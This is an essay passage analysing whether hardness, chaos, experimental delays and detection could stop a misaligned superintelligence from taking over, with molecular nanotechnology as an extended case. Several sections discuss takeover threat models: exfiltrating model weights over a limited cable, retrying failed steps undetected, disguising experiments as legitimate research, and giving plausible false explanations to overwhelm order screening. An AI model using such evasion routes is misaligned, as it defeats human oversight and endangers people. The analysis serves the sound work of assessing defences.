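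Some facts cannot be obtained even by theft. Raye points out that most past events have left no trace, and that some questions about cause and effect cannot be answered from recorded data, however much of it there is. A researcher who knows only that two things occur together may have to run an experiment, changing one to see whether it causes the other, and wait for the result.

Defenders can't always exploit an attacker's ignorance. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* gives the example of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence would not know the exact number, but people could not predict that its estimate would be 10 per cent too high, because the superintelligence could use the same reasoning to correct its estimate. This argument assumes that both sides have the same evidence. A householder who has hidden an alarm under the third stair has evidence that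 a burglar lacks, and can predict quite well where the burglar will go wrong.

### Hard problems

Computer scientists have a stricter notion of what no mind can do, which they call "hardness". Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, complains that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because, unlike hardness, it has no technical definition. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, gives the example of planning the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Every known method that always finds the shortest route becomes impossibly slow as the list grows. A superintelligence would face the same problem, so Adams proposes building the obstacles around AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do to protect messages.

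The proposal's weakness is that the hardness is mostly an assumption. Adams acknowledges that nobody has proved P ≠ NP, the conjecture that would make the route problem hard, though he writes that all serious researchers believe it. It was still open in early December 2026. But specialists had also widely believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption, until AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026, six months after his essay appeared. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that ciphers are secure. It would mean that no fast method solves every case of certain problems, while a cipher needs nearly all the cases it uses to be hard.

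A proven limit may affect both attackers and defenders. Raye cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a particular thing. Attackers therefore have no perfect method for finding the flaws in everybody's software, and defenders have no perfect method for checking whether an AI is safe to run. Both can still prove things about particular programs.

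A computationally hard problem may not stop an attacker who needs only a near-optimal answer or success in a particular case. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that by 2007 researchers had found a round trip through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. A route that close to optimal would serve a delivery company or an invading army well. *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that hardness results mainly concern methods that must handle every case of a problem. AlphaGo had to beat Lee Sedol only on the standard board, although Go becomes extremely hard as the board grows.

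An attacker can also bypass the hard problem, which protects a message only if solving it is the easiest way to read the message. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that America's National Security Agency had many ways of reading protected messages without a breakthrough in mathematics. It intercepted computers in the post to plant devices in them, tapped the cables between data centres, and obtained keys through legal orders or theft.

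### How many steps a takeover needs

Ball is highly confident that a misaligned AI would fail to take over the world, even without safeguards built specifically against it. He argues that a takeover involves too many steps that need money, depend on complex systems that are hard to predict, require facts that someone has deliberately hidden, or run into procedures with human oversight. His confidence comes from the combination of these limits, and he does not claim that any one of them would stop the AI.

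Ball's argument is much stronger when a failed step exposes the attacker than when the attacker can try again undetected. In an invented example, a takeover needs ten steps, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of success, so the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. If the AI can retry each failed step once, the chance for each step rises to 96 per cent and the chance for the plan to about 66 per cent. A second route to the same goal would raise it further.

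The reply that an AI only has to be better than people applies to these limits too, since people can't predict markets or read every secret either. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Scott Aaronson making the same point about computational hardness. He says that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours, not quick solutions to every hard problem.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much, because if an agent can't achieve much in a world full of unpredictable systems, humans should not have achieved much either. A defender of the argument would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth knowing, without also ruling out further human progress. The paper's reply has some historical support, since the Spanish conquistadors overthrew empires without being able to forecast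 the weather. Ball could answer that they had ships, weapons and local allies, and that they conquered particular empires, not the whole world.

The value of an advantage in intelligence may depend on the task. AI Impacts discusses an argument by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that it matters less for long-term goals. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, and conclude from this that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts, though sympathetic to arguments from chaos, thinks this unlikely. The Swedish figures might only mean that chief executives also need charm, and that few people have plenty of both charm and cognitive ability.

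### When a limit helps a defender

Ruling out some of an attacker's options, however many, does not produce a list of the rest. The limits in this section can make step 4 of the argument less likely to be true by removing winning attacks, but they cannot complete the list in step 2.

A limit protects a defender even without a list of possible attacks if it applies to every way of causing a particular harm. Suppose a trained AI's weights fill a terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits, and the only cable out of the building carries a million bits a second. Sending a full copy would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, however the AI got access to the cable. If the AI could compress itself to a tenth of the size, it would still need about nine days. The guards would not have to predict how the AI would get access, but they would have to notice the transfer before it finished.

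The same cable could carry a persuasive letter to an employee in a fraction of a second, and its limited capacity doesn't stop a technician from walking out with a disk. Each cap on speed, energy or reach limits one kind of harm by one route. The caps that help most also tend to be the least permanent. The cable's capacity is a real restriction, but only until somebody installs a faster one. Landauer's principle will always hold, but it allows so much computing that it would hardly restrict an attacker.

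One commenter on Heninger's essay thinks that people can control advanced AI by limiting its information and equipment, because "you don't need to understand the fire but the fuel supply". The comparison works as long as someone enforces those limits. Someone points out in reply that people who are not worried about AI are giving it as much of both as they can.

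## The need for experiments, as a delay and as a warning

An attacker that lacks a fact about the world may have to run an experiment to learn it. This could help defenders, because experiments take time and somebody may notice them. How much it helps depends on how far a superintelligence could replace experiments with thought.

### Why thought may not be enough

Thought alone often can't decide between theories that fit the same data. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 may guess that each number is double the last, so the next is 16, or that the gap between numbers grows by two each time, so the next is 14. A cleverer person could think of more rules that fit, but would still need to see the fourth number to choose between these two.

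A reasoner who knows the relevant laws could in principle calculate the result of an experiment instead of running it, but an exact calculation often takes too much computation. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Suppose a physicist allows each electron only ten positions in each of the three directions, or 1,000 in all. A straightforward quantum description needs a number for every combination of positions. That is 1,000^28, or 10^84, numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

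Physicists therefore use approximations, which are far faster but sometimes wrong, and check them against measurements. A designer can avoid part of the difficulty by choosing parts whose behaviour is easy to calculate and leaving a margin for error. Quantum computers may also make some of these calculations practical.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate how much a good reasoner can learn from a little data. His story *That Alien Message*, published in May 2008, is set on an Earth where one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit a second, and after a month and a half people have received about 4.2 million bits that form a picture from another universe. They have ten years to study each picture before the next arrives, and by the third picture they have worked out much of that universe's physics.

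Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might not be the leading hypothesis, but it would be "under direct consideration". He accepts that finite data limits what anyone can learn, since each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But this limit is generous, because twenty perfectly chosen bits could pick out one theory from a million, and a webcam frame can contain millions.

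A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that bits help only if they are relevant to the question. A 400-megapixel camera reveals little more than a toy one if the lens cap is on. The frames show that an apple accelerates downwards, but not that masses attract one another. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally. Newton's explanation requires an enormous object, the Earth, that is almost entirely outside the picture.

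A film of two apples would even seem to count against Newton, because the apples would not visibly move towards each other. By his law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about 1.3 × 10^-11 metres in the first second, roughly a tenth of the width of an atom. A slight draught would move them further. Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls and a delicate balance in a sealed enclosure to measure such a small force. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Their predictions for Mercury's orbit differ by about 43 arcseconds a century, a little more than a hundredth of a degree.

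Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. A superintelligence might well think of general relativity, since that takes only mathematics. titotal denies that the frames would give it a good reason to believe the theory, and is right, because the frames look the same under Newton's theory. An attacker usually needs a good reason to believe a theory, since a machine built on the wrong one may not work.

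A real AI could read about general relativity in an encyclopedia, so the dispute matters mainly for facts that nobody has established. Whether an AI could work out such a fact without new experiments depends on whether existing records contain the answer. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives an example in which they did. Astronomers first tested general relativity on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, but the theory already explained an old anomaly in Mercury's orbit, so careful thinkers did not need to wait for the eclipse. The example supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that good reasoning can make a new test unnecessary. But the reasoning relied on measurements of Mercury that generations of astronomers had collected with telescopes, and an AI could not get those measurements from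 a film of an apple.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose that a share w of a project consists of waiting that nobody can avoid, and that the rest is thinking. If the thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

As s grows, (1 − w)/s shrinks towards zero, so the factor approaches 1/w but never exceeds it. A ten-year programme with one year of waiting has a w of 0.1. Its researchers can't speed it up more than tenfold, however fast they think, so it still takes at least a year.

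Yudkowsky and Soares accept this principle and illustrate it with a shopping trip. A man spends two hours riding a horse to the shop and back, and one hour choosing his groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip from three hours to one hour and 12 minutes. Even if the travel took no time, the trip would be only three times as fast as before.

The next table shows how many months the ten-year programme would take, first with a year of waiting and then with a month.

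| Speed of thinking | With one year of waiting | With one month of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 120 | 109 |
| 10 times faster | 22.8 | 11.8 |
| 100 times faster | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 times faster | 12.1 | 1.1 |

Cutting the wait to a month hardly matters at the present speed of thinking, but it makes the project 11 times shorter for researchers who think a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect very fast thinkers to put much of their effort into reducing the wait.

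The same bound applies to ordinary research. According to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026), Anthropic wants to make research and development in the life sciences ten times faster. That is possible only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the time the work takes now. If patient trials take half the time needed to develop a medicine, faster thinking alone can at most double the pace. This example gives defenders only limited reassurance, because someone making a weapon doesn't have to prove that it is safe for patients.

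### Ways to wait less

The bound holds only for a fixed amount of waiting, and most of Yudkowsky and Soares's replies are ways to reduce that waiting. Total waiting is the number of rounds of experiments multiplied by the length of each round, where a round is a batch of tests that can all start together. For example, ten rounds of five weeks each take 50 weeks.

Faster proxy tests shorten each round of experiments. An engineer who wants to know whether a plastic seal will last ten years can heat it so that it ages that much in a month. But she has to know that heat causes the same kind of decay as time does, and she may need a slow test to find that out.

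Faster instruments also shorten each round of experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that an AI could instruct it directly instead of waiting for technicians to walk around a laboratory. Somebody would first have to develop this bacterium, probably through slow experiments.

Fifty one-week tests take one week if they run in parallel, but 50 weeks if the design of each depends on the previous result, however many laboratories are available. Parallel tests can also make quick, unreliable methods usable. If a test gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, the majority result of 25 independent tests is right about 98 per cent of the time. This calculation fails if the tests share a fault. For example, 25 studies in mice may all be wrong about people for the same reason.

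Richer data can also reduce the number of rounds, without shortening any of them. Human researchers often change one thing at a time because that makes the results easy to interpret. A mind with plenty of time to think could change many things at once and work out afterwards which change had which effect.

An attacker could also skip some tests by building a device that works whichever of the attacker's ten best guesses is right. Yudkowsky and Soares cite early GPS satellites, which engineers equipped to keep time with or without Einstein's correction. Such a design removes the wait altogether, provided the right answer is among the guesses and one device can allow for all of them.

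Thinking faster, or running more copies of the same mind, shortens the wait only if it leads to one of these methods. It probably would lead to some of them. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Human Genome Project, which mapped most of the genome in its final two years with better equipment. The project finished only two years ahead of its 15-year schedule because its researchers spent the early years without that equipment. Later researchers had it from the start, and a laboratory can now sequence a human genome in about a day.

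Their other example is the space probe, which engineers can't keep launching and correcting as programmers do with software. They think for a long time and try to get the probe right before launching it. But they also test its parts by shaking them, freezing them and putting them in vacuum chambers. Careful thought replaces test flights partly because engineers can do so many tests on the ground.

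### Learning from other people's experiments

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and says this doubt has become less common since AlphaFold 2. Google DeepMind's program predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks, often in minutes. The critics were wrong about the difficulty of the problem. But AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures in a public archive founded in 1971. Laboratories had measured many of these over months or years, so most of the slow experimental work was done before DeepMind began. An attacker could also avoid much of this delay wherever people have published enough measurements.

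Designing a protein that does something new still requires testing, though better designers need fewer rounds of it. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that, for one target the proteins had to stick to, 40 per cent of a Claude model's designs worked, compared with 3.7 per cent of the designs people entered in an earlier competition. If each design succeeds or fails independently, the chance that a batch of ten includes at least one that works is over 99 per cent for Claude and 31 per cent for the human entrants. Testing ten designs per round, Claude would nearly always need one round, and the human entrants would need about three on average.

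Anthropic's search for new enzymes shows which part of research thinking can speed up and which part still needs a laboratory. In September 2026 the company announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), the agents were told to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and sent 19 reports to people for review.

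An AI agent reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The pattern resembled the one in CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, explain that ordinary search programs find only features somebody has specified in advance. Experts can notice other oddities, but they can't read billions of sequences. Zhang (2026), in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that Anthropic hopes such searches will cut weeks or months of expert analysis to hours.

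The agents did not learn what the system does. Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNA molecules, but by the time of the announcement they had not shown that the enzyme was active. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) still described the function as unknown in a version dated 28 October, five weeks after the announcement. Even if someone had discovered the function that day, the search would have taken less than 3 per cent of the total time, so an instant search would have saved almost none of it.

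The originality of the finding is disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes a University of Copenhagen expert who says that his team had already given Claude details of their work, and that Anthropic's finding matches that work. Anthropic had announced that Claude made the discovery with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. If the expert is right, the case is weaker evidence that AI finds things people would miss. It is still good evidence about the delay, because whoever found the system first still has to do the experiments.

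For many tasks, nobody has collected the measurements. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that people have written a great deal about negotiating or running a company but have left few records of the actual steps, so an AI in a data centre has little to practise on. Simulation can't fill the gap if it depends on preferences that people reveal only when they act. Reed gives the example of Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about 12 hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, but the plan is useless within about five minutes of play.

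The mathematical results of October 2026 fit this view quite well. A computer can check a proof entirely within the data centre, so the AI systems had reliable feedback. Reed concludes that AI will become superhuman at most other things only through slow, expensive use in the real economy. This conclusion is less certain, because skill at one task sometimes transfers to another, and nobody knows how much transfer a better learning method would produce.

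### What an observer might notice

To run an experiment, somebody has to order materials, use a laboratory and dispose of failed prototypes, and large equipment uses a lot of electricity. Simulations leave fewer traces, but an AI that secretly used half its computing time to simulate proteins would be slow at its ordinary work, and its engineers might investigate.

Even a missing trace can be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Flyorov could infer this because he knew the field well enough to expect new papers on fission.

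The chance of detection depends heavily on how many experiments the attacker needs. If each order has an independent 2 per cent chance of making someone suspicious, 50 orders carry a 64 per cent chance of discovery. Better thinking that reduces the number of experiments therefore reduces the warning as well as the delay. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could order one bacterium with the genes to produce many different drugs, instead of asking a laboratory to make each drug.

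But the fastest methods are often easier to detect than slower ones. Running 50 tests at once takes a week instead of a year, but it requires 50 sets of equipment. An attacker with one small laboratory might attract less attention but have to wait much longer. Defenders therefore gain either more time or a better chance of noticing the attacker, unless the attacker needs only a few quick tests.

An attacker could also present its work as legitimate research. At the end of *That Alien Message*, the people of Earth discover that slow-witted aliens are running their universe as a simulation. They break into the aliens' computers, send disguised orders to laboratories, and pay a stranger to mix vials that arrive by post. The aliens never suspect anything. These steps are plausible because real laboratories fill orders for customers they have never met. But Yudkowsky was writing fiction, so he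 could make the first mixture work. If it had failed, the people of Earth would have needed more vials, more orders and perhaps another stranger.

Reed's slow route to superintelligence would give weak warning for a similar reason. People would see AI systems practising in shops, factories and ministries, but they would have invited the systems in, and the practice would not look like preparation for an attack.

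Observers may also see an experiment without understanding it. Anthropic's scientists have the complete DNA sequence of the new enzyme system and still don't know what it does. A clerk who saw that sequence in a customer's order could hardly tell whether it was dangerous. But the clerk could ask the customer to explain it, because noticing that an order is unusual takes much less knowledge than working out its purpose.

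Whether defenders would have enough staff to investigate suspicious orders depends on how long each inquiry takes. Suppose that laboratories receive a million unusual orders a year, one of them from an attacker, and that a screening program flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, producing about 10,000 false alarms. If each took an hour to investigate, six people could handle them all in a year. If each took two weeks, as physicists sometimes needed to understand the designs of the program MELVIN, the work would require about 450 people. An attacker would therefore be much safer with a plausible false explanation that takes two weeks to check.

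### Estimating how long a technology would take

Whether a year of experiments stands between an AI and a decisive weapon, or only a week, depends on the weapon. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) complains that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, proposes three steps:

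1. Choose a technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and sends the copies onward.
2. State assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Epoch AI found only one public example of this kind of analysis. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and estimated that it could double in size within weeks.

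One objection is that such forecasts never work. Epoch AI answers with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples and that the record might look worse if all the failures were visible. Tsiolkovsky also didn't predict when space travel would happen, which a defender would want to know.

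Another objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, for the same reason that a beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI answers by modeling something less capable. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too.

This reply gives the longest time a superintelligence should need, while a defender wants to know the shortest. To establish that, analysts would have to identify a delay that no amount of intelligence could remove, such as the time a cell takes to divide or a metal part takes to cool, and show that every route to the technology includes it. The result would also cover only technologies that somebody had thought to analyse. But if analysts studied ten very different weapons and found that each needed at least six months of visible work, defenders would have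 some reason to expect a similar delay for an eleventh that nobody had named.

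## Molecular nanotechnology as a test case

Molecular nanotechnology means building machines and materials by putting individual atoms or small molecules in chosen places. Writers on AI risk have argued about its timetable more than that of most technologies. Yudkowsky has long used it as an example of something a superintelligence could develop far sooner than people could, and critics have used it to show how far such claims exceed the evidence.

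The two sides often answer different questions, such as whether physics allows such machines, whether anyone could develop them from existing tools, and how long that would take. In 1903 a trip to the Moon broke no law of physics, but no engine could make it, and people did not land there for another 66 years.

### What Drexler proposed

The idea of molecular nanotechnology goes back to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". Feynman estimated that all the books ever written contained about 10^15 bits. At 100 atoms per bit, storing them would take 10^17 atoms, or a cube about 460,000 atoms wide. The cube would measure an eighth of a millimetre across, the size of a speck of dust. He knew the estimate was safe because DNA uses only about 50 atoms per bit. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's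 book, compares this with a modern two-terabyte memory card, whose storage element is several times wider than Feynman's cube and holds 1/57 as much.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler turned the idea into a research programme. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) reports that Drexler proposed in 1981 that people who could design proteins could use them to make machinery that positions reactive molecules with atomic precision. He described the possible consequences in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992).

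His central method is mechanosynthesis. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random, and the chemist chooses a temperature, pressure and mixture that make the desired product common. In mechanosynthesis, a machine carries a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and presses it there until a bond forms. One design in this tradition is a set of gears made of about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood.

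No one has built Drexler's molecular gears, but living cells are full of molecular machines made of protein, such as haemoglobin. Another, kinesin, walks along fibres inside nerve cells, carrying cargo at up to 200 steps a second. The ribosome makes proteins by following genetic instructions to join small molecules called amino acids into a chain, which then folds into a working part. It therefore controls only the order of the amino acids, whereas Drexler's machines would control where each bond forms in three dimensions and could build with stiff materials such as diamond.

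Ventura also distinguishes several achievements that people tend to confuse. A molecular motor can move without being able to build anything. A device that guides one chemical reaction is far from a factory, which needs pure supplies and a way to handle errors. A factory need not be able to copy itself, just as a computer chip plant does not make other chip plants.

### Whether physics allows it

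Yudkowsky and Soares begin their case with cells. An alga is a solar-powered factory about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can copy itself in less than a day, so physics permits very small machines that reproduce. But algae are soft and full of water, so they don't show that stiff machines could do the same in a vacuum or in open air.

Yudkowsky and Soares get from algae to Drexler's machines by arguing that evolution, not physics, keeps biology so far below what is possible. A useful mutation spreads slowly. If it raises reproductive success by a fraction s in a population of N, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to reach everyone. An advantage of 3 per cent in a population of 100,000 would take about 768 generations to spread.

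Evolution also rarely produces improvements that require several changes at once. Suppose an improvement needs five gene variants, each carried by a tenth of the population. Only one individual in 100,000 will have all five, so natural selection can rarely favor the combination. An engineer can make all five changes at once. The giraffe, for example, has a nerve that runs from its brain down the neck, around an artery near the heart, and back up to the throat. The route was direct in its fish ancestors, and no series of small, useful steps has shortened it.

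Strong covalent bonds join the links of a protein chain, but the forces that hold the folded chain in shape are mostly at least ten times weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution favoured this arrangement because a mutation in a loosely held protein often changes it slightly instead of ruining it. A designer who did not depend on mutations could use strong bonds throughout. But strong bonds have a drawback, because a machine must release its parts as well as hold them, and weak bonds make release easy.

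Yudkowsky and Soares take their most striking number from nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell, a sphere a thousandth of a millimetre across. He calculated that a shell of diamond or corundum could withstand 100,000 atmospheres but assumed a pressure of only 1,000, leaving a hundredfold safety margin. By his calculation, such cells would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as natural ones of the same volume, enough for someone to hold their breath for about four hours.

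Nobody has built the shell, or the valves that would have to open and close reliably at that pressure. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this design might fail. They use it to estimate how far biology is from the physical limit, and they answer doubts about the details by saying that a thousand failed designs do not matter if one works. That is a good answer when the goal is broad, such as carrying more oxygen, but it is weaker for a factory that can make almost anything, including itself, because such a factory needs many different parts that work together.

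The best-known opponent of Drexler's proposal was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters between the two men. Smalley had argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a machine controlling every atom in a reaction would need many fingers, and that these fingers, being made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. He also argued that they would be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger holding it and could not be released.

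Drexler replied that his machines "neither have nor need" such fingers. Each machine would hold a whole molecule by a handle and bring its reactive end to the right place. The molecule's other atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes guide reactions without a finger for each atom, so the objection cannot rule out every machine that does precise chemistry.

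Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but objected that known enzymes need water and cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. If Drexler's machines worked without water, they would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning arms would do what water does in a cell, and that keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer could change the position, the molecules or their surroundings.

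Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that a robot arm that pushes two molecules together will get a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and he expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "a very, very short list". The dispute had by then shifted from a law of physics to how many reactions would work, a question neither man could settle by letter.

### Whether today's tools can reach it

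A US National Academies committee came to a similar view in the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). The report finds no fundamental physical barrier to making patterns on a surface at the scale of single atoms, but it describes a "gulf" between such experiments and the cheap manufacture of large objects, which would need very few errors, very high speed and almost no wasted energy. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, welcomed the committee's call for experiments. Its *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quotes the committee's conclusion that reliability was very hard to predict and that experiments to support any prediction did not appear to exist.

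Freitas and Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who had worked on Drexler's ideas, had already set up the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s. They planned to master the basic steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Most of their output was theory. In one simulation, a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface failed four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time.

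The only experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, could not find out which simulation was right. After ten months it had only a few blurred images of a diamond surface. A microscope tip that loses its shape is easy to restore on silicon, but when working on diamond the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. The team switched to silicon, and the collaboration faded in the early 2010s without placing any carbon on diamond. In 2023 Moriarty said that nobody had yet used this kind of microscope to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

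Freitas and Merkle have since contributed to real progress. They are among dozens of authors at CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing. Its researchers use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures a tiny current between them. The usual difficulty is that nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged.

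Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this by swapping the two sides. They replaced the sharp tip with a flat piece of silicon and scattered tall molecules over the surface below. Each molecule acts both as a tip that images the flat silicon and as a tool that can react with it. To remove a hydrogen atom from the silicon, the researchers knock a protective iodine atom off one molecule, line the molecule up with the target and switch off the voltage. They then bring the two sides together, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each attempt until a bond forms. This removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

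Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the method to add atoms. They first cleared two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to make a landing site, and then pressed a pair of carbon atoms onto it. With nine such pairs they drew an X of 18 atoms. They also added a second pair to one already in place, which made a chain of four. Their results for building two of these chains side by side were:

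| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

These results count against the strong form of Smalley's objection. The tool released its carbon pair, so it was not too sticky, and one intended reaction after another worked in a vacuum without enzymes. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) provides an even better test of Drexler's advice to change the conditions when a reaction goes wrong. On bare silicon, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. To make a tool for removing silicon, the researchers replaced one germanium atom with carbon and shortened the legs that hold the tool to the surface. The new tool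 removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

Smalley's prediction of a short list has held up better so far. The company has shown that it can remove hydrogen, remove silicon and add carbon pairs, all on silicon in a very high vacuum. Most of the work took place at 4 K, or −269°C, though the silicon tool also worked at −196°C. The researchers infer what they have built by comparing microscope images with simulations, and the company owns the data behind the silicon experiments. Ball's point that an AI could not simply read everything a firm knows applies here too.

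Small errors also add up. If the four steps in the table are independent, the chance of building both chains without a mistake is about 70 per cent. At two atoms a step, the 3,500-atom gears would take 1,750 steps, and an even chance of a perfect result would require a failure rate of no more than about one in 2,500. Even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2 per cent. A builder who can find and repair mistakes needs less accuracy, and Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom by repeating the procedure. But repairs take time, and some mistakes may be buried before anyone sees them.

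Drexler's other route, through proteins, starts from much more developed tools, since AI programs can already design proteins that stick to a chosen target. But sticking to a target is far simpler than holding a reactive molecule in position while it forms a chosen bond. Yudkowsky and Soares note that proteins already help make bone and wood, which are not themselves protein, and consider it almost certain that genes could produce tiny devices that manipulate individual atoms. Ventura, who is sympathetic to Drexler, still calls the nanofactory a long-term goal.

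### How long it would take

Past forecasts of molecular nanotechnology have been poor. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010, and Drexler had earlier given a rough date of 2015. Drexler had been more careful in *Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book with two co-authors, whose answer to when it would arrive was "No one knows." The National Research Council calculated that if chip makers kept halving their smallest features every five years, they would reach the atomic scale in about 40 years, or around 2046. But a chip factory working at that scale would still not be a machine that builds other machines.

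Present methods are also extremely slow. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that arranged 37 molecules in a honeycomb on a copper surface. It needed about 900 moves over 25 hours, and a person occasionally had to repair the tip. The system slides whole molecules around rather than bonding them together one at a time, so its task is easier than mechanosynthesis.

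A millionth of a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^16 atoms. A tool that placed one pair of atoms a minute would need 48 billion years to assemble that much. Drexler told Smalley that suitable reactions could run at megahertz frequencies, or about a million a second. At that speed, one tool would need about 800 years, and a million tools would need seven hours. The proposal therefore depends on machines that make more machines, because 20 doublings turn one tool into a million. Until someone has a tool that can help make another, faster thinking cannot make up for the lack of tools.

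*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, an essay on an online forum, argues that even a superintelligence could not build a new kind of nanomachine without a lot of help from the best human laboratories. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because the chips on it behave as their makers specify. The parts of a nanomachine have no such specifications, so someone has to make and test them. The essay adds that these experiments would be hard to disguise as other research, because other research would not supply the missing facts.

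Yudkowsky replied that sceptics had once said much the same about protein folding. He added that a designer does not need to predict how every protein folds, because it can choose the few that are easiest to predict. Another commenter answered that the folding program AlphaFold 2 still makes errors, and that these would multiply in a long design carried out without tests.

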